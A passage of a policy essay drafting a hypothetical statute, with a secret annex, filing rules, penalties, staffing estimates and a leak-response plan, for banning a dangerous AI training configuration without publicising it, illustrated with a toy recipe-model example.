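- more than half of the training recipes are for soup;
- the model sees the recipes in alphabetical order;
- the reward rises as the model's sentences get shorter.

Suppose any one or two of these settings are safe, but all three together produce models that give dangerously short cooking times. One laboratory has discovered this and told the agency, which wants to ban Method M without teaching it to anyone.

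Recent bills offer little wording to copy because they describe finished systems. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence by what a system can do or "can easily be modified to exhibit". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill released on December 4, 2026, would require independent safety tests before use and ban the most dangerous systems outright.

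### Three versions of the public clause

Too revealing:

> No one may train a recipe model on data that is more than half soup recipes, in alphabetical order, with a reward that rises as sentences get shorter.

Too vague:

> No one may train a recipe model in an unsafe way.

Acceptable:

> 1. (a) No one may carry out a covered run except under a training plan that the agency has approved.
> (b) A covered run is any training of a recipe model for public use that takes more than 10^18 operations, counting linked runs together.
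> (c) The agency must approve a plan unless its data, objective or reward, model design, order of stages or amount of computation, alone or in combination, match an entry in Annex R.
> (d) An entry may describe only configurations likely to produce a model that gives unsafe cooking times.

| Element | Too revealing | Too vague | Acceptable | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned act | Using three named settings | Training "in an unsafe way" | Training without an approved plan | Developers know whether they have approval, and the text doesn't mention soup |
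| Inspector's test | Check the three settings | None | Count the operations, then compare the logs with the plan | Inspectors need something they can check |
| Way round it | Use 49% soup | Argue about "unsafe" | Stay below the threshold | Small changes to the method no longer help |
| Limit on secret entries | No secret entries | None | Unsafe cooking times only | The agency can't use the annex to ban other things |

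Paragraph (c) lists every part of the training configuration, so it doesn't point to the reward or the order of the recipes. The phrase "alone or in combination" should stay even if every entry concerns a single setting, because adding it later would reveal that somebody had found a dangerous combination.

### Purpose and knowledge

> 2. A person who knows that the law requires approval commits a crime by carrying out a covered run without an approved plan or by departing from an approved plan. A person also commits a crime by training a recipe model, in a run of any size, in order to make it give unsafe cooking times.

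The prosecutor has to prove that the developer knew about the approval rule, but doesn't have to mention soup. The draft avoids "wilfully", which Easterbrook called a "notoriously plastic word" in the riflescope case. A developer who honestly miscounts the operations commits no crime but may have to pay a civil fine.

The offence based on purpose has no size limit because it reveals nothing about the method. Like the British offence, though, it would not cover careless developers.

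### The annex and its public index

> 3. Annex R lists the configurations for which the agency must refuse approval. The agency publishes an index to the annex every January and July.

| Subject | Public index | Restricted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | How many there are | The three settings of Method M |
| Topic | "Configuration of a recipe model", for every entry | Which settings matter, and the margin around them |
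| Dates | How many entries the agency added or removed in six months | The exact start and expiry of each entry |
| Readers | Number of approved readers | Their names, and a log of what each one read |
| Evidence | Whether the independent reviewer agreed | The experiments |

Annex R binds the agency, and the developer's duties all come from the public text. This avoids the weakness of the nuclear security rule, whose restricted documents are guidance that can't be enforced. The agency should give the court a hash of each version of the annex so it can later prove what an entry contained on the day it refused a plan.

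### Notice to known developers

> 4. The agency sends this law and the filing instructions to every developer it knows is training recipe models. If a developer is using a configuration in Annex R, the agency may order the developer in writing to stop an identified stage of an identified run, whatever the run's size.

Publication alone would make the public clause binding. In *National Council of Agricultural Employers v. United States Department of Labor*, Ginsburg (2025) explained that a rule becomes valid against the public at large when the Office of the Federal Register makes it available for inspection. The annex can't be published this way. US law treats some outside documents as published if a rule incorporates them by reference, but they must be "reasonably available to the class of persons affected", according to the text that the Bureau of Land Management reproduces. An annex that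 most developers may not read would probably fail that test.

The letters mainly serve to prove knowledge. Pulungan's prosecutors relied partly on an online shop's notice that it could not export the riflescope. Judge Easterbrook replied that Amazon puts a similar notice on orange milk chocolate. A banner on a cloud provider's website saying that "some training is restricted" would also do little to prove knowledge.

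A letter also has to announce a final decision. In January 2021, the Labor Department posted what it called a final rule on visas for farm workers, with a warning on every page that only the Federal Register version would be official. The new administration withdrew it five days later, before the Federal Register office had put it on display, and Ginsburg held that it had never become final. A letter to developers about a "pending" order could fail for the same reason.

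*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which each country's agency would keep in touch with researchers who work near restricted subjects. The paper estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A mailing list could reach groups of that size, though it would miss newcomers. The agency should send everyone the same general letter, so that receiving one doesn't hint that the recipient's work is near a restricted subject.

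### Advance rulings

> 5. On the first working day of each month, the agency answers "approved" or "not approved" to every complete plan it received by the middle of the previous month. It may postpone an answer once, by one month. After three refusals in a year, companies under common ownership must explain their next plan in person. A developer may appeal to a court that can read Annex R.

A developer would normally wait two to seven weeks, which is within the usual range for US export and technology rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security promises to classify an exporter's product within 14 days and to give an advisory opinion within 30. Its connected-vehicle rule, *15 C.F.R. § 791.310*, allows 60 days, or longer if the bureau tells the applicant that it needs more time.

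A sealed check would screen the plans. Approval would mean only that the plan matched no entry, so the developer should not be allowed to advertise it as proof that the model is safe.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says exporters who can't classify a product have to explain which ambiguity stopped them. The agency could ask developers to do the same for the public clause. If 30 of them didn't know whether two runs were "linked", it could publish a clearer definition without changing the annex.

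The court would need rules for handling the annex. Export law already has a procedure for protecting national security information while a court reviews a decision, as another page from the Bureau of Industry and Security explains. The draft leaves out export law's internal appeal because the developer can't start its run while an appeal is pending.

### Penalties

> 6. The agency may order a developer to stop an unapproved covered run at once, and may fine the developer up to 0.1% of its annual revenue or research budget for each day of the run. A court may imprison for up to five years a person who commits a crime under clause 2.

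Current proposals are harsher. A bill in the U.S. Senate would fine developers at least $1 million a day for withholding required information about advanced AI or deploying it without complying. A 30-day violation would therefore bring a fine of at least $30 million, which is 0.3% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and fifteen years' funding for a university group with an annual budget of $2 million. Under the draft, the company would owe up to $300 million and the group up to $60,000.

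The Sanders and Casar bill would also require permits for advanced AI, and the head of a new department could change the threshold for needing one. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the bill includes 20-year prison sentences for the worst offenders and could bar individual employees from the industry for ten years. Twenty years in prison would be hard to justify for failing to file a plan. It might suit someone who deliberately set out to cause a catastrophe, which is far worse than anything a recipe model could do.

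### Review and expiry

> 7. An entry in Annex R lapses after 12 months unless the agency repeats the reconstruction test and the independent reviewer agrees that the entry is still needed. This law lapses after four years.

Renewal should depend on new evidence. The US had a weaker reason for adding years to its control on software for analysing satellite imagery. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the international group that was supposed to consider the control didn't formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for it in 2021.

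The official table of these controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, lists an end date beside each item, which is fair to exporters. In June 2026 it still included the description of this software, more than three years after the item's end date. An expired annex entry can stay secret, as long as the agency tells approved readers that it no longer applies.

### What the checks would find, and the staff they need

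The figures in this example are illustrative. Developers start 10,000 recipe runs a year, and 20 of those runs use Method M. The public proxy, the threshold in clause 1(b), flags 18 of the 20. It also flags 400 lawful runs (those that don't use Method M), so only 18 of its 418 flags, or about 4%, are correct.

The annex test then clears 380 of the 400 lawful runs. It can't clear the other 20 because the entry includes a margin around Method M to hide the exact settings. That leaves 38 flags, of which 18 (about 47%) are correct.

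Suppose a full review takes 40 hours, a quick check takes one hour, and an employee works 1,600 hours a year. Maintaining the annex takes three employees, or 4,800 hours.

| Version | Full reviews | Method M runs among them | Share that are right | Staff hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague clause, every run reviewed | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 400,000 | 250 |
| Acceptable clause, public proxy only | 418 | 18 | 4% | 16,720 | 10.5 |
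| Acceptable clause, proxy and annex test | 38 | 18 | 47% | 6,738 | 4.2 |
| Revealing clause, quick check of every run | 20 | 20 | 100% | 10,800 | 6.8 |

The revealing clause looks the most accurate and needs fewer staff than the proxy alone. But the table doesn't account for people who would read the clause and try Method M.

Even with the annex test, just over half of the plans that reach a reviewer are lawful. If the agency refused every match automatically, it would block 20 harmless runs a year. If reviewers let those runs through, the approvals would give hints.

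The annex test can't find the two runs that the proxy missed. Suppose a lower threshold would catch one of them but flag 2,000 lawful runs instead of 400, and the annex test still cleared 95% of the lawful runs. Reviewers would have to read 119 plans, 19 of them using Method M, and the agency would need about 7.2 staff. Hiring three more people to catch one more run is reasonable only if that run could do serious harm.

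A rule for the most capable models would involve far fewer runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 operations in April 2025, and two above 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81, respectively. These totals are cumulative and cover only released models, and a laboratory may carry out many runs for each release. With the staff time assumed in this example, the annex test saves time only if the proxy flags more than about 130 lawful runs a year. A frontier agency might still see fewer, and could then have its cleared staff read every plan.

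### Three developers

A large laboratory with cleared staff plans a run of 10^20 operations. Its engineers happen to have chosen the three settings of Method M. The plan matches the annex, and the agency refuses it. The ban works well here because the laboratory has the letter, knows the rule and would leave records if it went ahead.

The laboratory could still file a harmless plan and then sort the recipes alphabetically. An inspector who replays ten randomly chosen steps would probably notice that the early steps cover apples and the late ones zucchini. An engineer could also report that the order had changed without knowing why it mattered. The agency would have more difficulty with a cleared employee who read the annex and then moved to a company abroad, and it might not notice until that company's models began to give short cooking times.

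Next, a university group trains a small model with 4 × 10^17 operations and also happens to use Method M. The run is below the threshold, so the group doesn't have to file a plan and has broken no rule. This is one of the two runs the proxy misses. The agency would probably find out when the group published a paper on its model's odd cooking times, which would be too late to keep the method secret.

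The group might come forward sooner if it had somewhere to report the problem. Scher and colleagues propose that each country set up secure systems for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. The agency could then use clause 4 to order the group to stop, and could ask it to delay the paper. Clause 4 doesn't let the agency forbid publication, which would be a prior restraint.

If the group later trained a model above the threshold, the published clause would bind it even if nobody there had read it. The agency could fine the group, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove knowledge. A report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, found that small organisations "struggle to obtain effective notice" of new rules.

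The draft is weakest against a foreign developer that never received a letter, uses Method M to train an open-weight model with 5 × 10^18 operations, and posts the weights online. US courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so the draft probably doesn't cover the run. The 10,000 runs in the example don't include it either, so "18 out of 20" overstates the share of Method M use worldwide that the agency would catch.

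The agency could find the model by regularly testing popular downloads for unsafe cooking times. It couldn't tell from the weights alone that somebody had trained the model in alphabetical order. A letter to the developer might deter another training run, but it wouldn't recall the copies already downloaded. Stopping American websites from hosting the model would take a separate law on products.

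A treaty would help if the developer's government had joined. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, an international council could order an inspection of a suspected site. The council would decide by consensus, and its initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection. Once an inspection was ordered, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Searches might stop someone from removing a truckload of chips, but a developer could delete its training logs in minutes.

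### The day the annex leaks

The agency should write its response before the annex takes effect, because it may have only hours to act.

1. **Within 15 minutes,** anyone who suspects a leak calls the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the same limit for reports of security events at reactors.
2. **On the first day,** officials give the reply they give to every rumour about the annex, true or false, so that they don't confirm the leak. They also hold back any approvals that the leak might affect. Since the agency answers plans only once a month, outsiders may not notice the pause.
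3. **Within two days,** investigators work out which entry leaked and who has seen it. If the agency has worded each reader's copy slightly differently, a leaked passage will show which copy it came from. That doesn't prove who leaked it, since somebody may have stolen the copy.
4. **Within a week,** new teams repeat the reconstruction test with the leaked text. A fragment that mentions only soup may save a skilled team very little time.
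5. **The agency then decides whether to publish.** If only a few people have the entry, it can ask cleared staff at cloud companies to look for Method M. If thousands have it, the agency should publish the clause that names all three settings.

The clause that was too revealing may therefore become the best one after a large leak. Suppose 50 small developers, all below the threshold, see the leaked settings online and plan to try them, unaware of the danger. A clear public ban would stop 40 of them, but its publicity would prompt five extra runs by reckless developers who had missed the leak. Publishing is better if a reckless run is less than eight times as harmful as an unwitting one. If every reckless developer has already seen the leak, publishing adds almost no risk.

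The agency should have that clause ready as an emergency rule, but should not count on the Federal Register to publish it quickly. When the Labor Department asked for emergency publication of its visa rule in January 2021, the Office of the Federal Register replied that it couldn't meet the deadline because of a "relentless backlog". Ginsburg notes that an agency with good cause can put a rule into effect sooner by giving people actual notice, so the agency should send the new clause directly to developers, cloud companies and the websites that host models. Anyone below the threshold who was already using Method M would have to stop when they received the clause, but the agency couldn't punish them for using the method before then.
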